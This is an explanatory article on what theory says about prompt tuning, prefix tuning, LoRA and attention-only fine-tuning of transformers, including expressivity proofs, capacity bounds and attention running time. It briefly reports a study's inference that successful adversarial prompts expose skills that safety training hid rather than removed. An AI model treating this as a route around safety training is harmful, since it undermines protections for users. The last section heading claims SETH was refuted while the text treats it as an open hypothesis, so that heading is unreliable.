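# Training only prompts or attention weights: what theory says about training time and generalisation

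## What is frozen, what is trained, and what the theory measures

Fine-tuning takes a neural network pretrained on a large, general body of data and trains it further on examples of one particular task. For language models the network is nearly always a transformer, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Full fine-tuning updates every weight, while parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of parameters, often well under one per cent of the total, and leaves the rest frozen at their pretrained values.

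The first reason for training only a small set of parameters was to save storage, since every fully fine-tuned model is a complete new copy. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen et al., 2021) estimates that a hundred such copies of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, would take up about 35 terabytes, while one shared copy with a hundred small add-ons would need about 354 gigabytes.

Three of the best-known methods date from the first half of 2021. In January, Li and Liang proposed prefix tuning in *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) as a way to steer text generators. In April, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant simplified the idea to prompt tuning in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021). In June, Hu and colleagues proposed LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The methods act on different parts of the transformer, so defining them requires a description of one layer.

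### One transformer layer

A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of $d$ numbers for each token in a table of embeddings. Each layer takes the vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and returns $n$ new vectors of the same size, so layers can be stacked.

The first half of a layer, attention, moves information between positions. Three weight matrices turn each vector into a query $q_i = W_q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_k x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_v x_i$. The dot product of query $i$ with key $j$ gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

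$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad h_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j .$$

The output $h_i$ is a weighted average of the values. The queries and keys determine how much each token contributes, and the value matrix determines what it contributes. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key, keeps the scores from growing with the width. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores make the softmax's gradients almost vanish. In their matrix notation, the operation is $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k})V$. Real models run several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, and a fourth matrix $W_o$ combines the results.

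$W_v$ enters the formula differently from $W_q$ and $W_k$, which matters for training. With the attention weights held fixed, the output is linear in $W_v$, but $W_q$ and $W_k$ multiply each other inside the exponentials.

The second half of the layer is the feed-forward block, which acts on each position separately: $\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$. The matrix $W_1$ usually widens the vector to $4d$ numbers, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as $\max(0,\cdot)$, and $W_2$ brings the width back to $d$. The layer adds the output of each half to that half's input and normalises the result.

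### What each method trains

All the methods use gradients to lower the average loss on $N$ task examples, but they differ in which variables they train.

**Full fine-tuning** starts from the pretrained weights $\Phi_0$ and moves to $\Phi_0 + \Delta\Phi$, with no restriction on $\Delta\Phi$.

**Prompt tuning** keeps $\Phi_0$ fixed and trains only $m$ vectors placed before the embedded input, so the model receives $[p_1, \dots, p_m, x_1, \dots, x_n]$. Unlike the embeddings of a written prompt, these vectors need not match any real word. They can start at random values or at the embeddings of suitable words. *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (Li, Su and Collier, 2025) lists slow convergence and sensitivity to that starting point among the method's weaknesses.

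**Prefix tuning** goes further in and adds $l$ trained keys $\kappa_s$ and values $\nu_s$ to the attention of every layer. Splitting the softmax sum into its real and its added terms gives a revealing form, which Yao, Qian and colleagues use in *Theoretical Insights into Fine-Tuning Attention Mechanism* (2024), building on the common framework that He, Ma and colleagues set out in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021):

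$$h_i' = (1-\lambda_i)\,h_i + \lambda_i\,\Delta h_i, \qquad \Delta h_i = \sum_{s} \mathrm{softmax}_s(q_i \cdot \kappa_s)\,\nu_s .$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the share of token $i$'s attention that lands on the prefix, and the formula drops the factor $\sqrt{d_k}$ for brevity. The prefix scales down the old output and adds a new term. Within that layer, it cannot change the ratio $a_{ij}/a_{il}$ between the attention weights on two real tokens, and the limits of prefixes stem from this. A prompt vector $p_s$ works the same way in the first layer, except that its key and value are $W_k p_s$ and $W_v p_s$, so the frozen matrices tie them together. With a prefix, the key and value can be trained separately, and each layer has its own.

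**Attention-only training** adds trained updates $\Delta W_q$, $\Delta W_k$ and $\Delta W_v$ to the matrices $W_q$, $W_k$ and $W_v$ in each layer. The embeddings and feed-forward blocks stay frozen. Some versions train only one or two of the three matrices.

**LoRA** also changes weight matrices, but it restricts the form of the change. For a frozen matrix $W_0$ of size $d \times d$,

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r}, \quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times d},$$

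where the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. Training moves $A$ and $B$. Hu and colleagues started $A$ at random and $B$ at zero, so that the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the pretrained one. They applied the correction to attention matrices only, which makes their version a restricted kind of attention-only training. After training, one can add $BA$ into $W_0$ and run the model at its old speed.

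The first gradient step shows what the restriction does. Write $G$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ and $\eta$ for the step size. Full fine-tuning changes the matrix by $-\eta G$. In LoRA the gradient for $A$ is zero at the start, because it contains $B$ as a factor, while $B$ moves to $-\eta\frac{\alpha}{r}GA^\top$. The matrix therefore changes by

$$\Delta W = -\eta\left(\frac{\alpha}{r}\right)^2 G A^\top A .$$

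The random matrix $A$ compresses the gradient into $r$ directions and then expands it again, so *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the adapter as a gradient compressor. From the second step on, $A$ changes too. The loss then depends on the product of $A$ and $B$, so even a problem that is quadratic in $W$ is no longer quadratic in $A$ and $B$.

### Counting parameters

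RoBERTa-base is a useful example for counting parameters because many fine-tuning experiments use it. Liu, Ott and colleagues at Facebook released it with *RoBERTa* (2019), a study of how to improve the pretraining of BERT, an earlier model. It has 12 layers, width 768 and 12 heads. It has about 124.65 million parameters, including a final pooling layer of about 0.6 million that is left out of the 124.05 million on Keras' *RobertaBackbone model* page. About 38.6 million parameters are in the word embeddings and 56.6 million are in the feed-forward matrices.

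| What training changes | Formula | Parameters | Share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (full fine-tuning) | – | about 124,650,000 | 100% |
| All query, key and value matrices | $3d^2L$ | 21,233,664 | 17% |
| Prefix of 20 vectors in every layer | $2ldL$ | 368,640 | 0.30% |
| LoRA of rank 8 on queries and values | $4drL$ | 294,912 | 0.24% |
| Prompt of 20 vectors | $md$ | 15,360 | 0.012% |

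In the table, $L$ is the number of layers. The formulas for LoRA and the prefix come from *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning without Introducing New Latency* (2023). Each $768 \times 768$ matrix has 589,824 parameters, and a rank-8 correction to it has 12,288, or 1/48 as many.

Published counts often differ from those in the table above. For the same model, *RoCoFT* (2024) lists 0.61 million trained parameters for prompt tuning, 0.96 million for prefix tuning and 0.89 million for LoRA. Each exceeds the count in the table by about 0.59 million, the size of the usual classification head, a small network that turns the last layer's output into a label. If the head accounts for the difference, the experiment trains nearly forty times as many parameters in the head as in a 20-vector prompt, and it tests the trained head as much as the trained prompt. Lester and colleagues avoided this problem by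 having the frozen model write out the label as text.

In prefix tuning, Li and Liang found that training the prefix directly was unstable, so they generated it by passing a smaller trained matrix through a large feed-forward network. They discarded the matrix and network after training and kept only the prefix. With an internal width of 512, the formula in *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning without Introducing New Latency* gives about 9.9 million parameters during training, for a prefix of 368,640 parameters.

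### Three parts of test error

The count alone does not tell how well a method will do. Let $\hat{\mathcal L}(\theta)$ be the average loss of model $\theta$ on the $N$ training examples and $\mathcal L(\theta)$ its expected loss on new data. A method can reach some set of models; let $\theta^*$ be the best of them on new data, and $\theta_T$ the one that $T$ training steps produce. Then, averaging over the random draw of training examples,

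$$\mathbb E\,\mathcal L(\theta_T) = \mathcal L(\theta^*) + \mathbb E\big[\hat{\mathcal L}(\theta_T) - \hat{\mathcal L}(\theta^*)\big] + \mathbb E\big[\mathcal L(\theta_T) - \hat{\mathcal L}(\theta_T)\big].$$

The identity is exact because $\theta^*$ does not depend on the sample, so its average loss is the same on training data as on new data.

The term $\mathcal L(\theta^*)$ measures expressivity as the error that remains with the best possible setting of the trainable part. The middle term reflects optimisation and is large when training has stalled or has not had time to find a good setting. It can be negative when training fits chance features of the sample that $\theta^*$ does not fit. The last term is the generalisation gap, which grows when training fits those features. A theorem on training time bounds the number of steps needed to reduce the middle term. A theorem on sample complexity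 must bound the whole sum, because it gives the number of examples needed to reach a stated test error.

Full fine-tuning can reach every model that LoRA or attention-only training can reach, so its expressivity term is never worse than theirs. The comparison is less straightforward for prompts, because they lengthen the input instead of changing existing weights. The generalisation gap can be smaller for a method that reaches fewer models, because it has less freedom to fit noise.

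A linear example puts numbers on the trade. Let the label be a weighted sum of 100 independent standard normal inputs plus noise of variance 1. A pretrained model has slightly wrong weights, and least squares refits $k$ of them from $N$ examples. If the squared errors of the frozen weights add up to $b$, the expected squared error on new data is

$$(1+b)\,\frac{N-1}{N-k-1}.$$

Refitting all 100 weights leaves $b = 0$. Suppose that refitting only ten well-chosen weights leaves $b = 0.5$. With 200 examples, the full refit has a test error of 2.01 and the partial refit has 1.58. With 2,000 examples, the full refit does better, with an error of 1.05 against 1.51. The two errors are equal at 281 examples.

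Li and Liang saw the same pattern in real text. Prefix tuning beat full fine-tuning on average when there was little training data and did slightly worse when trained on 225,000 news summaries, though their tasks differed in more than dataset size. In other cases the difference is small. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that the two methods gave RoBERTa-base accuracies within 0.7 percentage points of each other at every LoRA rank from 1 to 64.

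The linear example also makes partial training look slightly better than it is, because the least-squares solution doesn't depend on the starting values of the refitted weights. Gradient descent starts from the pretrained values, and stopping early keeps the weights near them. This somewhat limits overfitting in full fine-tuning, so the parameter count alone overstates its tendency to overfit. Much of the theory is about finding a measure to replace that count.

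### Why the proofs use small models

The example was a teacher–student model, in which a known function (the teacher) produced the labels and a model of the same form (the student) learned from them. The student's test error had a formula because the distribution of the inputs was known and the student was simple. Nobody has such a formula for English text, and in a deep transformer the gradient of each layer depends on all the others, so it isn't feasible to calculate by hand how the weights change during training.

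Theorists who want exact statements about training typically study a single attention layer, often with one head and no feed-forward block. They draw the data from a synthetic distribution, such as sequences in which a few tokens carry the label and the rest are noise. They can then track the trained vectors or matrices step by step and compare the resulting error with the lowest error possible given the teacher, the model that generates the labels.

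Such a result can refute a general claim. If a prompt provably reaches a lower test error than full fine-tuning in one solvable model, however small, then full fine-tuning is not always at least as good. The proof does not show how often real tasks resemble that model. Results of this kind also give mechanisms and rates, such as how the number of steps grows with the rank or the noise, and researchers can look for the same dependence in a large model. The constants do not transfer, so a proof that 50 examples suffice in one layer gives no estimate for a model with billions of weights.

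Upper bounds alone cannot show that one method needs less data than another. One theorem may show that LoRA reaches some error with 1,000 examples, and another that full fine-tuning reaches it with 10,000, but the second bound may be loose. Showing that full fine-tuning needs more data requires a lower bound, a proof that no smaller number of examples is enough, and such proofs are rarer. Many analyses also assume plain gradient descent with very small steps, whereas Hu and colleagues, like most people who fine-tune language models, used Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter separately.

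## What a trained prompt can and cannot make a frozen transformer do

Expressivity is the one part of test error that theorists can study without analysing training. They ask what the frozen model can compute if the prompt can be anything. For a single attention layer, most of the answer follows directly from the softmax formula.

### Why a prefix cannot reorder attention

Take one attention head and one token $i$, and write $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}$ for its score on token $j$. A prefix vector with key $\kappa$ and value $\nu$ adds one more score, $u_i = q_i \cdot \kappa/\sqrt{d_k}$. The scores on the real tokens stay as they were, because they depend only on frozen matrices and on the same inputs as before. Each attention weight therefore keeps its numerator, and only the denominator grows:

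$$a'_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{u_i} + \sum_l e^{s_{il}}} = (1-\lambda_i)\,a_{ij}, \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i} + \sum_l e^{s_{il}}}.$$

Multiplying by the values and summing gives the formula stated earlier, here for a single prefix vector: $h_i' = (1-\lambda_i)h_i + \lambda_i \nu$. Petrov, Torr and Bibi conclude in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023) that the input affects how far the output moves towards $\nu$ but does not change $\nu$ itself.

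A token might spread its attention over three others with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If a prefix is added whose exponentiated attention score is 1.5 times the sum of theirs, the prefix takes 1.5/2.5 = 0.6 of the attention, and the other weights become 0.2, 0.12 and 0.08, still in the ratio 5:3:2. A stronger prefix key pushes all three weights towards zero in the same proportion, and a weaker one lets them recover.

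With a longer prefix, $\nu$ becomes a weighted average of several values, so the direction of the shift can in principle vary from token to token. Petrov and colleagues found that trained prefixes varied it little, because attention was divided among the prefix positions in nearly the same way whatever the input. They suspected that this was because a single vector in their set-up has two conflicting roles, attracting attention through $W_k$ and supplying a useful value through $W_v$. Separate keys and values, as in Li and Liang's prefixes, remove that conflict, but the ratios between attention weights on the input tokens stay fixed, because the derivation does not depend on how $\kappa$ and $\nu$ are produced. In the first layer of LLaMA, a language model from Meta, a trained prefix left the relative attention on the input unchanged and shifted the output in a constant direction, as the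 formula predicts.

Changing the query or key matrix overcomes these limits. Suppose the new task needs the attention weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The first score has to fall by $\ln 2.5 \approx 0.92$ and the third has to rise by the same amount. Adding $\Delta W_q$ to the query matrix adds $\delta = \Delta W_q x_i$ to the query, so $\delta$ must satisfy three linear equations, one for each key. These have a solution whenever the three keys are linearly independent. The matrix $\Delta W_q = \delta x_i^\top/\lVert x_i\rVert^2$ then produces the required $\delta$, and it has rank one, the smallest rank a LoRA correction can have. A change to the key matrix can have the same effect. Either change adds a term to the score that depends jointly on tokens $i$ and $j$, which a prefix cannot do within the same layer.

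With several heads, a prefix has some flexibility because each head has its own $\lambda_i$. It can suppress one head by taking nearly all of its attention, while taking hardly any in another. This lets it choose among the attention patterns learned in pretraining, but it cannot create new ones.

Petrov and colleagues concluded that prefix tuning is strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning. Their derivation shows that changed weights can do things a prefix cannot. The conclusion also requires that weight training can imitate everything a prefix does, which the derivation does not show. Oymak and co-authors (2023) describe a one-layer data model in which a trained prompt succeeds and self-attention without one fails.

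### Sorting digits with a prefix

Petrov and colleagues tested the argument on transformers small enough to train from scratch. In the simplest experiment, they trained a model with one layer and one head to sort ten digits into ascending order, and it sorted 91 per cent of sequences without a mistake. Full fine-tuning on descending order brought it to 85 per cent on the new task and 0 per cent on the old one. A one-vector prefix trained on descending order scored 0 per cent on that task. The pretrained head attended to the smallest digits first. Full fine-tuning reversed this order, but the prefix did not.

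A second model, with one layer and four heads, had learned four tasks at once: sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to every digit and adding two to every digit. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so the model did one more or less at random and scored 22 to 25 per cent on each. A prefix worked very well for this model because it already had the required attention patterns and only needed a signal to select one.

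| Pretrained model | Task | Prefix | Weight training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head, sorts up | sort down | 0% | 85% (full fine-tuning) |
| 1 layer, 4 heads, four tasks | any one of the four | 90–98% | – |
| 40 layers, 4 heads, four tasks | sort up, then add one | 93% | – |
| 40 layers, 4 heads, four tasks | count equal digits | 1% | – |
| 4 layers, 4 heads, four tasks | count equal digits | 0% | 92% (LoRA, rank 1) |

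The third and fourth rows concern tasks that the model had never seen. Sorting and then adding one combines two skills from pretraining, and a prefix of ten vectors reached 93 per cent. Replacing each digit by the number of times it occurs requires a skill that none of the four pretraining tasks had taught, and the prefix failed. A transformer with two layers and two heads can solve this task exactly, so it is not hard in itself.

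In the last row, rank-1 LoRA had exactly as many trained parameters as a prefix of twelve vectors, so the prefix did not fail simply because it had too few. But the LoRA corrections went only into the feed-forward blocks, so this does not directly test changing queries or keys. It shows that the same number of parameters can have more effect in one place than in another.

Petrov and colleagues also concluded that if prompts can only bring out skills a model already has, then a successful adversarial prompt means safety training hid an undesirable skill without removing it. That inference depends on their toy results carrying over to large pretrained models, which they left as an open question.

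### What changes with several layers

The fixed-ratio result holds layer by layer, for fixed inputs to the layer. A prefix in the first layer changes the inputs to the second, and so it can change the attention there. Leave out feed-forward blocks, residual connections and normalisation, as Petrov and colleagues did, and write $t_i$ for the first layer's original output and $\mu$ for the value of its prefix. The second layer then receives $(1-\lambda_i)t_i + \lambda_i\mu$. With $H = W_q^\top W_k$ for the second layer, its score before scaling is

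$$(1-\lambda_i)(1-\lambda_j)\,t_i^\top H t_j + \lambda_i(1-\lambda_j)\,\mu^\top H t_j + \lambda_j(1-\lambda_i)\,t_i^\top H\mu + \lambda_i\lambda_j\,\mu^\top H\mu .$$

When $\lambda$ is the same for every token, the last two terms are equal for all $j$ and cancel in the softmax. This leaves the old score, scaled down, plus $\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\mu^\top H t_j$. The extra term can reorder the attention, for example by raising the weight on every verb in a sentence, but it is the same whichever token is attending. To make one token attend to verbs and another to nouns, the score needs a new interaction between $t_i$ and $t_j$, which full fine-tuning can add as $t_i^\top \Delta H\, t_j$. When $\lambda$ varies between tokens, the prefix has a little more freedom, because the scalars $\lambda_j$ also depend on content.

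Depth therefore weakens the limit without removing it, since a prefix can still fail on the counting task in a 40-layer model. Petrov and colleagues also gave an extreme case in which a frozen feed-forward block destroys the information in its input, for example because one of its matrices is zero, and no prefix can restore it.

### Two examples that no prompt fits

A limit on attention patterns does not by itself show that a prompt will fail to fit any particular training set. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) gives a set of two examples that a prompt cannot fit. The inputs $[x_1, x_0]$ and $[x_2, x_0]$ end in the same token, and the layer must produce a different specified vector at $x_0$ for each.

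The proof combines the fixed-ratio formula with a little geometry. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the frozen layer's attention outputs at $x_0$ in the two examples, and let $p$ be the average value that $x_0$ collects from the prompt. The same $p$ appears in both, since it depends only on $x_0$ and the prompt. Suppose that the feed-forward block maps no two vectors to the same result. Then each target requires one particular attention output, $g_1$ or $g_2$, and a successful prompt has to satisfy

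$$(1-\lambda_1)h_1 + \lambda_1 p = g_1, \qquad (1-\lambda_2)h_2 + \lambda_2 p = g_2 .$$

If the data make $h_1$ and $h_2$ perpendicular to each other and to both $g_1$ and $g_2$, no $p$ satisfies both equations. The dot product of the first equation with $h_1$ gives $p \cdot h_1 < 0$, while the dot product of the second with $h_1$ gives $p \cdot h_1 = 0$. A longer prompt does not help, because it still delivers a single average $p$.

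Training the feed-forward block removes the obstacle, since the two attention outputs differ and the block can learn to map each to its own target. Wang and colleagues checked this with ten-dimensional vectors. Beyond a certain length, extra prompt tokens no longer reduced the error. Training the feed-forward block brought it almost to zero, and rank-2 LoRA on that block brought it below $10^{-10}$.

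Their theorem assumes a single head, query, key and value matrices of full rank, and a well-behaved feed-forward block. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, objected that full rank is unrealistic. In BERT-base, each head's value matrix has rank at most 64, while the width is 768. They proved a version that allows several heads and approximate answers, and requires only a bound on the size of the feed-forward matrices and a width greater than $h^2 + 2h$ for $h$ heads. BERT-base meets the width condition, since its 12 heads require a width above 168. Under these conditions, prompts can reach only a very small part of all the possible outputs for inputs that share a token.

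Wang and colleagues also compared parameter counts with LoRA, and that comparison is weaker than it first looks. They showed that LoRA on the feed-forward block can memorise $n$ examples with $O(nd)$ trained parameters, as long as the block has at least $n$ hidden neurons. For any one-layer transformer, they also constructed $n$ examples, with $n$ below the width $d$, that need at least $n$ prompt tokens. But $n$ prompt tokens contain $nd$ parameters, which is the same order as the LoRA figure. The prompt's true requirement may be higher, and Wang and colleagues thought this might partly explain why LoRA does better in practice, but the two bounds don't prove a gap. (How many examples a low-rank update needs before it generalises is a separate matter.)

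For deeper models, Wang and colleagues gave a sufficient condition for prompt tuning to fail. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most that its output can change per unit of change in its input. If every attention block and every feed-forward block has a Lipschitz constant below 1, the whole transformer is invertible, so no prompt can make it fit data in which two different inputs have the same output. Their bound for attention grows with the size of the prompt vectors, so the condition may no longer hold when those vectors are large. When they tuned prompts for LLaMA 7B on a textual entailment task, the spectral norm of the prompt kept rising until the loss levelled off. This is consistent with the theory, but other mechanisms could also cause the rise.

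### Transformers built to respond to a prompt

Other theorems show, by contrast, that prompts can have almost unlimited power. The paper by Petrov and colleagues that showed the limits also gives a small example of this power. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^V$ ways of assigning one response token to each possible input token. One ordinary prompt token can select at most $V$ of these, but one trained vector can select any of them, provided that the transformer has suitable weights. The vector stores the answers as its coordinates $m(1)/V, \dots, m(V)/V$, where $m(x)$ is the desired response to $x$, and the frozen weights look up the entry for the input token.

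The universality theorem of Wang and colleagues extends this idea to sequences. For any Lipschitz constant and accuracy $\epsilon$, there is a single transformer which, given the right prompt, comes within $\epsilon$ of any sequence-to-sequence function with that constant. Wang and colleagues prove this by rounding all inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves finitely many functions, and giving each function a prompt as its label. For example, if the input and output are single numbers, each rounded to one of ten values, there are ten inputs with ten possible outputs each. That makes $10^{10}$ functions, so ten digits are enough to label any one of them. A large network then computes the function that the prompt labels.

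Later work made the network smaller. In 2024, Petrov and co-authors proved a result for prefixes that needs only one attention head and a depth that grows linearly with sequence length, according to the survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025). *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduced the network to one single-head attention layer and two feed-forward layers of enormous width.

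One layer suffices in one theorem and fails in another because the proofs make their choices in a different order. Wang and colleagues fixed the layer and then looked for data that no prompt could make it fit, whereas Hu and colleagues fixed the class of functions and then designed a layer for it. The fixed ratios hold inside their layer too, but their construction only needs attention to give different outputs for different combinations of prompt and input, however small the difference. The feed-forward layers then map each output to its answer, and for $L_p$ prompt tokens and $L$ input tokens their width grows like $(1/\epsilon)^{d(L_p+L)}$. The feed-forward block in the impossibility proof lacks this capacity.

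*A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) shows that an eight-layer transformer needs far fewer prompt tokens to approximate a continuous function if its first layer uses a specially designed activation function. But if the number of tokens is fixed, their coordinates need more digits of precision to single out one function among more candidates.

All these constructions choose the weights to suit the prompt, so they give no guarantee for weights that pretraining produces. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, instead use a one-layer transformer with random, untrained weights. They show that, with probability one, it can approximate any given function from a broad class of smooth functions when given a suitable prompt.

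Their prompt stores $n$ sample points $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, one pair in each prompt vector. The layer is to return an average of the labels in which label $i$ has a weight proportional to $\exp(-\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2/2w^2)$, so that nearby points count most. This is a classical method called the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, and $w$ sets how quickly the weights fall off. Expanding the square gives

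$$-\frac{\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2}{2w^2} = -\frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{2w^2} + \frac{x \cdot x_i}{w^2} - \frac{\lVert x_i\rVert^2}{2w^2}.$$

The first term is the same for every $i$ and cancels when the weights are normalised. The rest is linear in $x$, like an attention score. Each prompt vector therefore has to satisfy a small system of linear equations, which almost surely has a solution when the matrices are random and wide enough. The token for $x$ also attends to itself, which adds a term that is not in the estimator. Hsu and Lai suppressed this term by adding a constant to all the prompt scores.

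The input here is a single token, so there are no attention ratios among input tokens for a prompt to leave unchanged. The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with the one-layer limit, but for the same reason it is little help with tasks such as sorting, which depend on relations between tokens. For Lipschitz functions on a two-dimensional surface, its error bound shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the bound takes four times as many prompt vectors. In ten dimensions it takes 64 times as many.

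### How much a prompt can store

Meyer and colleagues took an arbitrary transformer instead of a specially built one and counted. Let there be $k$ inputs, each with an output of $m$ tokens, and let every token vector have $d$ coordinates and norm at most $r$. With an error tolerance of $\varepsilon$, there are at least $(r/3\varepsilon)^{dmk}$ distinguishable lists of outputs that somebody might ask for. If the transformer has Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$, nearby prompts give nearly the same outputs, so prompts of $m_p$ tokens can produce at most $(3\Lambda r/\varepsilon)^{dm_p}$ distinguishable lists. Once the first number overtakes the second, prompts can reach only a vanishing share of the possible lists. The crossover comes at

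$$k\,m = m_p\,\frac{\log(3\Lambda r/\varepsilon)}{\log(r/3\varepsilon)},$$

so the number of arbitrary input–output pairs that a prompt can fix grows at most in proportion to its length.

With $r = 30\varepsilon$ and $\Lambda = 1{,}000$, each prompt token can account for about five output tokens. Deep networks can have far larger Lipschitz constants, because the layers' constants multiply, but the capacity depends on $\Lambda$ only through its logarithm. Even $\Lambda = 10^{36}$ gives about 38 output tokens for each prompt token. The result covers masked attention, in which each token attends only to earlier ones, as in most current language models.

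This bound concerns arbitrary outputs. A pretrained model already gets much of a typical task right, and a prompt that selects an existing skill stores very little information. In the sorting experiments, for example, one short prefix changed the answer to every possible input because the sorting procedure was already in the weights.

Meyer and colleagues also proved that the number of input-output pairs a prompt can make the model memorise has a ceiling, however long the prompt is. Attention takes weighted averages, so a very long prompt affects the model only through the distribution of its vectors, and vectors of bounded size form only finitely many distributions that differ noticeably. The ceiling is much too high to explain why language models do worse on long contexts, although Meyer and colleagues presented it as the first formal proof of why this happens. Its leading factor is $(2\Lambda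 r)^d$, which for $2\Lambda r = 10$ and BERT-base's width of 768 comes to $10^{768}$ pairs. Models do worse on long contexts for other reasons, long before they reach this limit.

Their criticism of the universality constructions is more telling. In the theorem of Hu and colleagues, a prompt of length $L\lambda$ suffices to memorise a dataset, with

$$\lambda = \big(2\epsilon^{-1}C(dL)^{1/2}\big)^{dL}$$

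in the Euclidean norm, where $C$ is the Lipschitz constant of the target function. The length has a simple interpretation. There are $\lambda$ grid inputs, and the prompt has room for $L$ output tokens for each, so it is again a complete answer table. Meyer and colleagues worked out the case of just two examples with two tokens each, at BERT-base's width, with $C = 1$ and a generous error of 30. They reported a prompt of more than $10^{10^{640}}$ neurons. Putting the same values into the formula gives a prompt of about $10^{641}$ tokens, and a doubly exponential number like theirs matches the width of the feed-forward layers instead. Either figure is absurd beside the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the universe.

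Hu and colleagues described $L\lambda$ as a lower bound on the prompt length needed. Their theorem shows only that this length is enough for their construction, which covers every function in the class even when the task is to fit two examples. The absurdly large figure therefore doesn't show that real prompts need to be long, but it does mean the theorem gives no useful estimate of what a prompt of practical length can do.

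### Prompts made of real words

Most prompts that people write are made of ordinary tokens and are called hard prompts. They are less flexible than trained vectors, which can take values in between those of tokens. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies hard prompts for transformers that generate text one token at a time.

Yu and colleagues studied the problem of deciding whether any hard prompt meets a target loss, given a transformer, a list of queries with desired answers, and a limit on prompt length that is polynomial in the length of the answers. They proved that this problem is NP-complete, even for a single query and answer. A proposed prompt is easy to check, but a fast method that always decided whether one exists would also give fast methods for every problem in NP. The theorem concerns the worst case over all transformers, and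 prompt searches on ordinary models often find useful prompts.

They then showed that a hard prompt's length has to suit the answer's length. If the prompt grows more slowly than the answer, it hardly changes the average loss per token when the answer is long. If the prompt is much longer than the answer, its tokens together take nearly all the attention and leave little for the query. This happens because hard prompts use a fixed vocabulary, so attention scores in a given model are bounded, and no query token can score high enough to outweigh a very long prompt. The model then gives nearly the same answer to any two queries that have the same length and the same last token. With $N$ such queries that have different correct answers, the loss cannot fall much below $\ln N$, the loss from guessing uniformly among the $N$ answers. Prompts whose length is proportional to the answer's can avoid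 both problems, but Yu and colleagues proved this only for certain transformers.

Hard prompts also lack the universality proved for trained vectors. For some sets of queries, no transformer can produce every possible set of answers at a given loss using hard prompts of polynomial length.

The same paper bounds the generalisation gap. Count a prompt as successful on an example if the loss there is below some threshold. With a vocabulary of $T$ tokens, $N$ random examples and any prompt of at most $\ell$ tokens, the success rate on the sample and the success rate on new data differ by at most

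$$\frac{\sqrt{8\,\ell\,\ln(T+1)} + \sqrt{0.5\,\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt N}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. For a prompt of 20 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound with 10,000 examples is 0.43, which is of little use. Bringing it down to 0.05 takes about 730,000 examples. Because the bound holds for every transformer and every distribution of data, practical prompts can generalise from far fewer. Its dependence on length is essentially the best possible, however. Yu and colleagues constructed cases in which a prompt whose length is a fixed fraction of $N$ fits its sample and fails almost everywhere else. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a 90 per cent failure rate, 0.4 prompt tokens per example are enough for this.

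### Running time after the refutation of SETH

Hu and colleagues also studied how quickly a model can process a prompt together with its input, as opposed to how quickly the prompt can be trained. Ordinary attention on $n = L_p + L$ tokens computes $n^2$ scores, or ten billion per head for 100,000 tokens. They considered methods that approximate the attention output with a small error, and found that how fast such methods can be depends on $B$, the size of the largest entry in the queries, keys and values.

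When $B$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{\log n}$ and the token width grows no faster than $\log n$, they gave an algorithm that runs in almost linear time, $n^{1+o(1)}$. It replaces the exponentials in the softmax with a low-degree polynomial, which is accurate when the scores are small. This approximates the $n \times n$ table of exponentials by a product of two thin matrices, which a computer can multiply by without writing out the table. The result does not depend on any unproven hypothesis. The condition on the width is demanding, though. For 100,000 tokens, $\ln n$ is about 11.5, while a BERT-base head uses 64 dimensions.

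For larger entries, with $B$ around a constant times $\sqrt{\log n}$, they claimed that no algorithm can do substantially better than quadratic time, assuming the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). According to SETH, for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $k$ for which no algorithm solves $k$-SAT in time $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$. Here $k$-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables satisfies a formula whose clauses have $k$ terms each. SETH implies the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c > 0$.

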